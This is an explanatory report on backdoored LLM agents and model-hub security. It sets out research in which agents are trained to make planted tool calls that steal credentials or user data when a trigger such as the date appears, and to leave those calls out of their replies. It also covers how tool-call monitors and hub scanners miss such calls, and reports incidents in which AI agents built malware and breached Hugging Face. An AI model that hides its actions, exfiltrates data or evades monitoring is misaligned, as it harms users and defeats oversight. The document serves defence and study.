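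### Where a planted action enters

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent which servers are low on disk space. The model can't check the servers itself, so it writes a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and what to do with it, and the agent program runs that call.

| Step | What a backdoor changes | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer types the request | Nothing | Nobody, because the request is ordinary |
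| The agent program adds a system prompt, with the date and a list of tools | Nothing, though the trigger may be here | Nobody, if the trigger is something like the real date |
| The model writes its tool calls | It adds a planted call beside the one that checks disk space | A program that inspects calls, or a person who approves them |
| The agent program runs the calls | The planted call takes effect | Whoever reads the logs of the network or the affected service |
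| The model reads the results and writes a reply | It reports the disk space and omits the planted call | Nobody who reads only the reply |

The best time to prevent harm is after the model has written a tool call and before the program runs it. Many agent programs ask the user for permission at this point, but users soon stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

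Most of those requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and people may be more careful with their own files than in a test environment. Even so, an adopter shouldn't rely on a tired user to notice one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones.

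### BadAgent

Wang and colleagues gave an early demonstration of backdoored agents. They fine-tuned three open models, with 6 to 13 billion weights, for three jobs: running commands on a Linux computer, navigating websites and shopping online. When triggered, the agents downloaded a malicious program, clicked a hidden button or bought the attacker's product. The trigger for the Linux agent was a phrase in the user's request. The trigger for the other two was on a web page that the agent visited, so the attacker could set it off without access to the agent.

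Attack success rates ranged from 85% to 100%, and the agents never took the planted action without the trigger. Further fine-tuning on clean data left the rates at 90% or more, but it greatly weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding models.

The attack needed no more than 500 poisoned examples, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that these made up half the fine-tuning data in the main experiments. When Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 20%, the Linux backdoor worked 100% of the time with one fine-tuning method and 35% with another. They did not measure whether the agents' replies revealed the planted action.

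### SilentCall

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) is mainly about concealment. In the study, the attacker is the model's publisher, who controls how the model is trained but not how adopters use it. The adopter picks the model for its benchmark scores and may monitor its tool calls, but does not inspect the weights or try to provoke bad behavior.

The trigger is the date in the system prompt. Before 2026, the agent does only what the user asks. In 2026, it also makes a second call, which sends the machine's credentials to an outside storage account. Neither the user nor the attacker has to type anything unusual. An adopter could test such a model for months before 2026 without seeing the second call, unless the tests included future dates. All the triggered tests used dates in 2026, so they don't show whether the behavior would continue in 2027.

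Pallakonda and colleagues planted this backdoor in two Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each, they also trained a control on the same conversations without the poisoned copies. They gave every model the same 1,000 requests twice, once with a date before 2026 and once with a 2026 date. The last column of the table gives the average score on 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety.

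| Model | Correct tool call on ordinary requests | Planted call with trigger | Planted call without trigger | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, clean fine-tune | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, poisoned fine-tune | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean fine-tune | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 56.0 |
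| Qwen3-8B, poisoned fine-tune | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 55.4 |

The poisoned models were much better at the advertised task than the originals, so an adopter would have had a reason to choose them. The smaller model lost 6.6 points on the benchmarks, but its clean control lost 7.2, so the loss came from fine-tuning, not the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues also tried adding a reinforcement learning stage, which raised the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

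None of the backdoored model's replies mentioned the planted call when the software always chose the most probable token, the standard setting in these tests. With more random sampling, fewer than 0.4% did. When Pallakonda and colleagues put the same call and its result into a conversation with the original model, over 90% of that model's replies mentioned the upload.

Fine-tuning alone was enough to teach the model not to mention the extra call. To make each poisoned example, Pallakonda and colleagues took a clean conversation, changed the date and inserted the call. They left the later replies unchanged, so the model trained on thousands of conversations in which the assistant made the call and never mentioned it. The planted call came with the requested one at least 95% of the time, so the user still got the work they had asked for.

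### How many poisoned examples it takes

Pallakonda and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B another 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%, which happened in 63 runs. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and it became common only with about 1,000 or more.

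They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters but their share does not, and say that grouping the runs by share shows no steady trend. Yet their figures show a clear overall rise, with one dip. The backdoor was installed in none of the runs with a share below 15%, in about 46% of those between 25% and 35%, and in 85% of those between 55% and 65%. This doesn't refute their conclusion, because runs with a high share usually had a high number of poisoned examples too. The minimum of 750 examples is better evidence for that conclusion than the grouping by share.

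*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger, however much clean text they trained on. The number of poisoned samples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The paper left open whether this holds for agents. SilentCall extends the finding to one planted tool call, though the minimum number of poisoned samples is higher.

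BadAgent worked with fewer than 750 examples on other models and tasks, so that figure is not a general safety limit. Near the boundary, success also depends heavily on chance. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. A company that unknowingly fine-tuned on poisoned data could not tell from the loss whether the model had learned the backdoor.

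The clean examples taught the model when not to act. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors stayed hidden, with false trigger rates of 2% or less, compared with only 7 of 27 when there were fewer. With 795 clean examples, the typical backdoored model made the planted call on 94% of ordinary requests, which any test that recorded tool calls would expose.

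### Four ways to look for the planted call

A backdoored model sampled at a high temperature sometimes makes its planted call without the trigger. At a temperature of 2, the backdoored models did this on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. The control models never made the call in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, a tester would need about 150 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once.

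The tester would also have to recognize the backdoored action. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for a string they had planted themselves. An adopter wouldn't know what string to search for, but could look for an unexplained destination that keeps appearing in unrelated tasks. Nobody has measured how well that works.

**Auditing the weights.** Pallakonda and colleagues asked whether poisoned training moves the weights further from the base model's than clean training does. For each table of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

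D = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all x

F(x) is the share of the fine-tune's weights that are at most x, and G(x) is the same share for the base model. The largest D was 0.0067 in the poisoned 4B model and 0.0030 in its control. It was 0.0410 in the poisoned 8B model and 0.0280 in its control.

Part of this gap arose because the poisoned models had twice as many examples and so trained for longer. When the number of training steps was equal, the 8B model's ratio was 1.25 instead of 1.46, below the threshold of 1.3 that Pallakonda and colleagues suggest. They also trained only one control of each size, so they can't say how much D varies between clean models. The auditor has to train such a control with the publisher's recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misreport.

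Four alignment benchmarks covering truthfulness, bias and refusals did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. The poisoned 8B model scored within 0.3 points of its control on TruthfulQA, and both poisoned models did better than their controls on XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals. Such benchmarks average over ordinary questions, and the backdoor barely changed the answers to those.

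**Checking each tool call before it runs** requires no access to the agent's weights. A classifier with 66 million parameters first labels each call safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. Critical calls go to a larger language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested this on 3,181 planted calls and 6,826 legitimate ones. The classifier alone caught every planted call but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding Qwen3.5-2B as the second model cut the false positive rate to 1.73% while still catching every planted call. At that rate, an agent making 500 legitimate calls a day would have about nine blocked. The average delay was about half a second per call, but almost a third of the test calls were malicious, and far fewer calls would need the slower check in ordinary use.

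The perfect detection rate is weak evidence about other attacks, because all 3,181 planted calls were the same command placed in different conversations. The classifier gave them all the same score to four decimal places. The command was new to the classifier, but its training rules listed credential theft as critical, so it had learned to flag this kind of call. A planted call that changed one line of a configuration file might look routine.

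When Pallakonda and colleagues used a smaller second model as the checker, it let two planted calls through. In both conversations the user was asking about credentials for a cloud storage service, so the theft resembled the task. An attacker could choose an action that fits the model's advertised job and could test it against the published checker before releasing the model. Anthropic's automated check faced more varied attacks. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of the attacks that the evaluator Apollo Research had built to find its weaknesses.

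### Stealing data through a search tool

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) describes a backdoor for agents that remember their users and can search the web. The attacker publishes a model for a specific group, such as people who stream video or people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. The trigger is one to five words that this group often uses, such as the name of a dementia drug. When the trigger appears, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request.

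Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7 billion to 20 billion weights. The attack success rate was above 94% in every case. On general questions, one-word triggers had false trigger rates of about 1%, and longer ones had rates of at most 0.3%. But many ordinary questions from the target group would contain the trigger words, as the attacker intends.

Two widely used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not stop the theft. Both were set up to check the text returned by a search, but the stolen data left in the outgoing request. Adopters therefore need to check outgoing requests too, and these filters might work if used for that.

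The attacker's server can also return text that leads the agent to ask the user for more details. Zhang and Pei estimate that this could extract almost eight of ten personal details in five turns. They calculated the figure from the success rates of separate steps and assumed the user keeps answering, so it is an upper bound rather than an observed result.

### What an adopter can limit

An adopter who can't rule out a backdoor in an agent can still restrict what the agent is able to do. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). The risks it lists include gaps in accountability and agents gaining more privileges than intended.

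An agent should have only the tools its task requires. An agent that summarizes documents, for example, needs a tool for reading them but not one for running arbitrary commands. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026), Haryati and Zychlinski trained Qwen3-8B to leak a secret through name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's address. The model leaked the secret only when it had a tool for running commands. Instructions are no substitute for limiting tools. In 20 trials with system prompts that forbade unrequested commands, the model ran its planted command every time.

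Zhang and Pei recommend separating tools that read private data from tools that send data out, so that no agent can use both in one task without explicit approval.

**Network access.** The adopter can block all connections except those to a short list of approved addresses. Name lookups need to be restricted too, because Haryati and Zychlinski's model leaked its secret through them when the firewall blocked all other traffic. When they allowed lookups only for approved names, nothing got out, and the refused lookups revealed the attempt. The list has to be narrow, because if it includes a whole cloud storage service, an agent could still upload files to an attacker's account there.

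The calls planted by SilentCall and by Haryati and Zychlinski both took secrets from the environment where the agent's commands ran, so passwords and access keys should be kept out of that environment. A separate program can instead issue a credential that works for one task and expires soon afterwards. The adopter can also leave a decoy credential where the agent can find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, so any attempt to log in with it is strong evidence of theft.

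Records of what an agent did should come from the network and the services it uses, where the model can't alter them. When Haryati and Zychlinski asked their model whether it had run any commands, none of its answers disclosed that it had. The planted command's output was also unreliable. In one test it reported success although the network had blocked the leak, and in another it reported nothing although the secret had gone out. Logs help only if a person or an alerting program reads them.

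Human approval is still worth having for payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, provided the requests are rare enough for people to read. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about the approach rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people read plans more closely.

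Limits on what an agent can do don't prevent harm through actions it is supposed to take. A shopping agent with permission to buy can buy the attacker's product, and a coding agent can put a malicious script in a file it was asked to edit, as Fogel and colleagues showed with an altered chat template. The adopter has to check the order or the changed code itself, because the agent's summary may leave out the harmful part.

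## What a model hub can screen at upload

An adopter who checks a download protects only themselves, and the next adopter has to repeat the work. A hub could run many of these checks once, when the publisher uploads the files. Hugging Face already scans uploads, but mainly for malicious code.

### What Hugging Face scans for now

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time a publisher changes a repository. Each file gets an "ok" or "infected" badge, and the repository shows a warning if any file is unsafe. The hub advises the publisher to remove the file but doesn't block it. Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV adapted to AI models.

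Pickle, the default format for weights in the PyTorch software library, needs a separate scan. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python runs when it loads the file, and they can call functions from other software on the computer. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub reads the instructions without running them, lists the functions they import and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof and that users must judge for themselves whether a file is safe.

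A list of dangerous functions will always have gaps. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete list would have to cover almost every Python library, and introduces a scanner that accepts only functions on an approved list. ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the pickle scan had not flagged, probably because their publisher had compressed them in an unusual format.

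The hub also searches uploads for passwords and access keys that publishers left in by mistake, which protects publishers more than adopters. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the hub emails the publisher when it finds a password or key that works.

Three security companies add their own results. Protect AI's scanner, described in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. Hugging Face notes that code in a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyzes any code it finds. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would also appear on the hub's file pages.

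None of these scans tests how a model answers. JFrog and VirusTotal analyze behavior, but only what a piece of code would do if someone ran it. Other hubs may scan less. Microsoft, for example, offers malware scanning for "high-visibility models" in Foundry, its AI platform.

### Poisoned templates passed every scan

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF models with poisoned chat templates to Hugging Face, and no automated scan flagged them. Their screenshot of one, a backdoored Phi-4, shows a completed scan with no warnings. They later removed the models. The scans missed the poisoned templates because the scanners look for malware and unsafe file formats, and these templates are plain text that uses standard template commands.

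In July 2026, a year after Fogel and colleagues reported the problem, Hugging Face's documentation listed five kinds of scan: malware, pickle files, secrets, Protect AI and JFrog. None was for templates or model behavior. Poisoned templates were still online when Düzgün scanned the hub in late November. Hugging Face then disabled those repositories, but it isn't clear whether the company has changed its automated checks since.

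Another gap came to light the same week. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake models, discovered by JFrog, that stole credentials from anyone who allowed the models' own code to run. One had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, so it can act quickly once someone reports a problem.

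In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the model hub for $12.9 billion and promised to keep it open to models from every developer. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let NVIDIA control a key distribution point for AI. The purchase is not yet complete, although some reports say it is. As of December 4, the companies still aimed to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

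### False alarms at the scale of a hub

Suppose a hub ran a backdoor scanner on all 3,273,389 public repositories that Düzgün counted, and that 100 of them had a backdoor. Suppose also that the scanner did as well as GPT-6 Astra did on full fine-tunes in Bulut's study. Given summaries of weight changes, GPT-6 Astra caught 85% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones.

The scanner would find 85 of the 100 backdoored models and raise about 72,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in 850 would be right. The table shows how this changes if the scanner still catches 85% but flags fewer clean models.

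| False positive rate (illustration) | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 72,000 | 1 in 850 |
| 0.1% | 3,300 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.01% | 330 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.0026% | 85 | 1 in 2 |

The figure of 100 backdoored repositories is a guess. If there were 10,000, about one in nine flagged repositories would have a backdoor. But the error rates are optimistic, because a hub usually lacks the kind of brief that GPT-6 Astra worked from, and because the rates exclude LoRA adapters, on which the method failed.

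Microsoft describes its scanner's false positive rate as low, but zero false alarms on 13 clean models is far too little evidence to support using it on a whole hub. At 95% confidence, the rate could be as high as 21%, which would produce over 670,000 false alarms. To show that a scanner reaches the rate in the table's last row, researchers would need to run it on about 115,000 clean models without a false alarm.

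A second test could remove many false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two such tests, each with the error rates from Bulut's study, would leave about 1,600 false alarms, and one in 23 of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because a harmless but unusual fine-tune can trigger both tests.

### What it would cost

Published run times for single models allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. The table assumes that an hour on a graphics card costs $2 and that every repository needs one scan.

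| Check | Time per model | Time for 3.27 million models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights with a known base | 30 seconds | 27,000 hours | $55,000 |
| Hypothetical one-hour backdoor scan | 1 hour | 3.3 million hours | $6.5 million |
| BAIT, with its slowest reported time | 24 hours | 79 million hours | $157 million |

The first row assumes 30 seconds for each comparison, the upper limit that Zeng and colleagues gave for their method, AWM. The last row uses 24 hours, which is a minimum because BAIT had not finished examining a small Gemma model by then. The one-hour row is an assumption. Microsoft calls its scanner efficient because it only has to run the model, not train it, but gives no run time in its announcement. The total for the one-hour row is slightly more computing time than DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3.

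Many repositories don't contain language models, so the real totals for the two backdoor scans would be lower. But very large models would take longer and need several graphics cards. Microsoft tested its scanner only on models with up to 14 billion weights.

Scanning new uploads would be much cheaper than scanning everything already on the hub. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026, and Düzgün's scan covered 226,310 in November. If the counts are comparable, the hub gains roughly 200 repositories a day. Even if each scan took 24 hours, the hub would need only 200 graphics cards, at about $9,600 a day. Scanning revised versions of existing models would add to this cost.

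With a false positive rate of 2.2%, those 200 uploads would produce four or five false alarms a day. A small team could review that many, but might not be able to tell whether each alarm was false. In the Jane Street contest, people spent weeks on a model and still mistook its quirks for a backdoor. At the rates in the illustration, the team would see a real backdoor only about once every six months, and people who review mostly false alarms tend to become less careful.

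### Who could supply the reference models

Some audits need the developer's original weights or template. Hugging Face already hosts many of these, including earlier revisions, so it can compare an upload with its declared base without the publisher's help. It could also keep reference copies, or at least hashes, of base models that their developers later withdraw.

Developers should still sign their own files, because an intruder who could change both a model and the hub's reference copy could make them match. Stokel-Walker reports that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026.

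Bulut's method compares a suspect fine-tune with clean ones made from the same base. Clean fine-tunes are harder to supply because someone has to train them for each base and each common training method. A hub, a security company or a publicly funded laboratory could do this for the most popular bases. Publishers are well placed to do it because they know their own training methods best, but a dishonest publisher could submit a supposedly clean fine-tune with the same backdoor, which would make the suspect model look normal.

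If NVIDIA completes the purchase, the hub's owner would screen its competitors' models as well as its own. Publishing the reference hashes and test methods would let outsiders check whether it treats both equally.

### What a hub can check reliably

Templates are the easiest place to start. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates across the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories. At 15 minutes each, one person could review them all in about 20 weeks. The hub could then compare each uploaded template with the approved ones and send only new templates to a reviewer.

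Fogel and colleagues suggest searching chat templates for suspicious patterns. A poisoned template typically loops through the messages, checks the user's words for a particular phrase and then adds an instruction to the system prompt. They say a scanner that checks for this combination would have caught both poisoned files in their demonstrations with agents, but they did not measure how often it would flag harmless templates. An attacker could also disguise the template to avoid detection.

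The pattern would probably have missed Mir2k's templates too, because they added their instruction to every conversation without testing for a phrase. A list of approved templates would have caught them, just as Trail of Bits' list of approved functions can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But with such a list, every honest publisher with a customized template has to wait for a review or accept an "unreviewed" label.

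A template check has to run on every change to a repository, since Mir2k added the poisoned templates days after uploading the models. Hugging Face already runs its malware scan on every change, so it could run the template check at the same time. The check also has to cover every GGUF file in a repository, not just the first.

Checking file structure is also practical at this scale, as Düzgün showed by scanning the whole hub and finding hidden programs. A hub would need to read only the start of each GGUF file to check its template and length. Reading 20 MB from each of the 1.8 million GGUF files Fogel and colleagues counted would total 36 TB, under 2% of the 2.56 PB Faisal reports for all GGUF repositories.

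Exact copies are easy to match by hash. KIberblick identified the malicious model on Ollama from the hash in its public listing, without downloading the model. If hubs shared the hashes of files they had removed, they could find such copies automatically. Hash sharing only catches files that attackers reuse unchanged, but comparing an upload with the developer's original exposes any alteration. A hub could check a quantized copy by repeating the conversion, if the publisher stated how it was done.

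A hub can also test whether a model descends from the base its publisher declares. Zhu and colleagues' test missed no related pairs in their main experiment, so a hub using it should rarely accuse an honest publisher of naming the wrong base, at least after ordinary training. A match would not rule out an edit like PoisonGPT's.

No current method can screen uploads for hidden behavior in general. Existing scanners recognize only particular kinds of backdoor, and their false positive rates are too high or too uncertain for use across a whole hub. If the hub showed the scan results, an attacker could upload one version after another, under different accounts, until one passed.

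A hub could still use behavioral tests on a small number of models, such as the most downloaded or those someone has reported. Backdoors would be more common among reported models than across the hub, so a larger share of the flags would be correct. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a wider defense.

### Whether to block, label or inform

The argument for blocking is that many people never see a warning. A warning on the repository's page doesn't reach people whose programs download models automatically. Malicious models can also spread quickly, and the ones Düzgün found had thousands of downloads within a week. Some companies already block flagged models themselves, using a service that, according to *4M Models Scanned*, Protect AI offers its paying customers. People who download models at home usually have no such protection.

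Blocking flagged files can also remove safe or useful ones. JFrog says that existing scanners wrongly flag so many safe models that security teams start to ignore the alerts. It sells a competing scanner, which it says reduced false positives by 96%. False positives would do more harm if each one also took an honest publisher's work offline. Some flagged files also have a legitimate purpose. Hugging Face demonstrates its scanners on a public repository containing files that those scanners flag, and researchers need openly labeled backdoored models such as BadSeek to test their detectors.

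Hugging Face's handling of "uncensored" models shows how hard it is to block models based on their purpose. Its content policy bans models designed to gain unauthorized access to systems or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker found that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left others online, including some by the same creator, and did not explain why. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering uncensored models to everyone creates obvious risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the removal of refusals possible, said he was "a bit torn".

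The case for blocking tampered models is stronger than the case for blocking "uncensored" ones, because people who download an uncensored model know what they are getting. But the hub would need clear evidence of tampering, such as a file that matches known malware or has a program hidden after its weights. The hub should stop downloads of such a file while a person reviews it. A statistical flag for hidden behavior is not clear evidence of tampering.

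Labels are less disruptive, but they can mislead. An adopter who sees an "ok" badge might think that someone has tested the model's answers, when the badge means only that ClamAV found no malware in the file. Fogel and colleagues' poisoned Phi-4 also had a completed scan. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face may call a model dangerous when JFrog doesn't call it malicious, or vice versa.

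None of these sources measured how people interpret the badges, so the amount of false confidence they create is unknown. Removing the badges would hide useful warnings about malware. The hub could instead replace a general "ok" with the specific facts it has established, for example that the template is identical to Google's or that the weights descend from Gemma 4 31B. Next to these facts, it should say whether anyone has tested the model for backdoors and, if so, name the test and the kinds of backdoor it can find.

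## How serious weight tampering is beside other supply chain attacks

Hubs and adopters have to divide their time between looking for hidden behavior in weights and looking for fake accounts, malicious scripts and altered templates. Security companies' investigations of several attacks on Hugging Face users in 2026 give some idea of how to divide it.

### Attacks on real users

On November 24, a new account published what looked like a tuned version of Llama 3.2. According to ThreatRoundup, which summarizes JFrog's investigation, the files contained a credential stealer instead of a model. It ran if someone loaded the files with trust_remote_code enabled, a setting that allows Python code supplied by a model's publisher to run.

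JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the fake model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second fake. JFrog found no sign that either fake had stolen anything from anyone else, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

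A campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in the fall did make money. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The repositories targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, and they also depended on `trust_remote_code`. The most popular one had 28,412 downloads by October 28 and contained no model. Its script mined cryptocurrency, disguised itself as a Linux system process and removed rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

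Hugging Face deleted the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The Protect AI and JFrog scans on the hub had not flagged the most popular fake. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents for each of the campaign's 32,000 downloads. It warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. The researchers saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

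An attacker can also inflate the download count. In May, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the model card of an OpenAI release and told users to run a script, which fetched a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated.

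The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined over four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Larger totals like this need more caution because they count scanner flags, not confirmed attacks. Even a malicious file may be someone's experiment. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that one of the oddly compressed models the hub's scanners missed was apparently a proof of concept.

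### Whether anyone has confirmed a backdoor in public weights

None of these attacks depended on what a model had learned. News reports can suggest otherwise, because security companies also use "backdoor" for code that gives an attacker remote access to a computer. The Next Web says JFrog and ReversingLabs found "hidden backdoors" in models in 2024, but these were code of that kind.

Düzgün found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories by checking templates and file structure, a method that could not have found a backdoor in the weights. The closest candidate for such a backdoor in a widely used model is DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write less secure code when prompts mention certain political topics. CrowdStrike, which reported the behavior, thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained it in deliberately.

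*ATLAS* (2026), a catalog of attacks on AI systems from the US nonprofit MITRE, labels techniques by maturity as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". "Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the catalog by these labels to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

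PromptRiskDB's *Poison AI Model*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry on changing a model's weights, labels the technique "demonstrated", the middle label. All three of its case studies are exercises, and only one, PoisonGPT, involved changing a model's output. By contrast, PromptRiskDB's *Embed Malware* labels malicious code in model files "realized".

PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Models* also has the "realized" label, but the label doesn't prove that anyone has released a model with a malicious backdoor. The category covers any poisoned model on a public site, and the more specific entry on changing weights has only the lower label.

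The attacks that Düzgün, HiddenLayer, JFrog and Pluto Security documented include no confirmed case of harmful behavior secretly trained into public weights. But these investigators were looking for malicious code and templates, so their results can't rule out that such a model is in circulation.

### Five kinds of attack compared

The rows of the table overlap in practice. An attacker can use an impersonated repository to deliver malicious code, a poisoned template or altered weights.

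| Attack | Seen against real users | Attacker's cost and skill | Immediate damage | Detection | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when a model loads | Yes, including the fake Qwen2 models | A short script | Theft or remote control as soon as the model loads | A person can read the code, but scanners often miss it | Can outlast the model's deletion |
| Impersonated or hijacked repository | Yes, for impersonation | A free account and a copied model card | Depends on the files | Easy if the account is fake, hard if it is genuine but hijacked | Until the hub removes it, and longer in copies |
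| Poisoned template | Yes, in five models in November 2026 | Under ten lines of text | Needs a model that obeys, and often an agent or user who acts | Easy to compare with the developer's template | Until the adopter replaces the template |
| Poisoned training data | "Realized", according to ATLAS | About 250 documents in one study, plus a way into the training data | None until someone trains on the data | Very hard among trillions of tokens | Can affect every model trained on the data |
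| Tampered weights | "Demonstrated", according to ATLAS | Minutes to hours on one graphics card for a simple backdoor | None until the trigger appears | A trusted original exposes the change but not its purpose | Passes to copies and can survive further training |

A hijacked repository would be the most dangerous way to deliver altered weights, because adopters would download them from the legitimate account. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole internal credentials. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company saw no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models.

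Poisoned training data also changes the weights, but the publisher may not know about it. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites a study in *Nature Medicine* in which replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, that is 10 million tokens. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint directly doesn't have to get that much text past a developer's filters, but has to persuade people to use an unfamiliar model.

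### The case that weight tampering is overrated

Easier attacks make money sooner than weight tampering does. The people behind the fake Qwen2 models trained nothing, did not need a working model, and earned money as soon as a victim's server began mining. A criminal who wants quick money has little reason to build a backdoor and wait for someone to trigger it. This argument is weaker for an attacker who wants a company's source code for the next two years, who needs to stay undetected far longer than a miner that an administrator notices after six minutes.

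Malicious code has to run only once to do harm, whereas a backdoored model must be good enough for people to keep using it. Mithril's chief executive told Vice that it was "rather unlikely" anyone had used PoisonGPT in production.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people download a model with malicious loading code and 2,000 let the code run. The attacker then controls 2,000 machines. Suppose another 10,000 people download a backdoored agent model. If 2% keep using it, a tenth of those give it access to something valuable, and the trigger reaches half of these, the attacker has ten victims. The attacker gains more from the backdoor only if each victim is worth more than 200 times as much as one of the machines. That is implausible for mining cryptocurrency but quite possible for stealing industrial or government secrets.

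Some attackers could replace a model that people already use, so they wouldn't need to persuade anyone to adopt a new one. PromptRiskDB's other two case studies describe ways to do this. In 2023, Trend Micro found over 8,000 private container registries exposed on the internet. These registries store packaged software that a company's servers download and run. About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents, and they held more than 1,000 different AI models. The same year, a researcher who posts as threlfall_hax created Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organizations. Employees asked to join, and the researcher could then replace any model they uploaded there.

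An attacker can choose a trigger that reaches the model without the attacker having direct access to it. SilentCall's trigger was the date, and an attacker can also choose a product name or put the trigger on a web page that an agent will read. This partly answers the last objection, that an outsider can't easily put a secret phrase into a company's internal assistant. However, a tester is more likely to come across a common trigger than a secret one.

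### The case that it is underrated

Few people test public weights for backdoors, and the available tests miss many kinds, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that backdoored models are rare. Suppose there are 20 such models and investigators have a 5% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That chance would fall below 5% only if there were at least 59 such models. If investigators had a 90% chance of finding each model, the chance of finding none would be 1% even with only two models.

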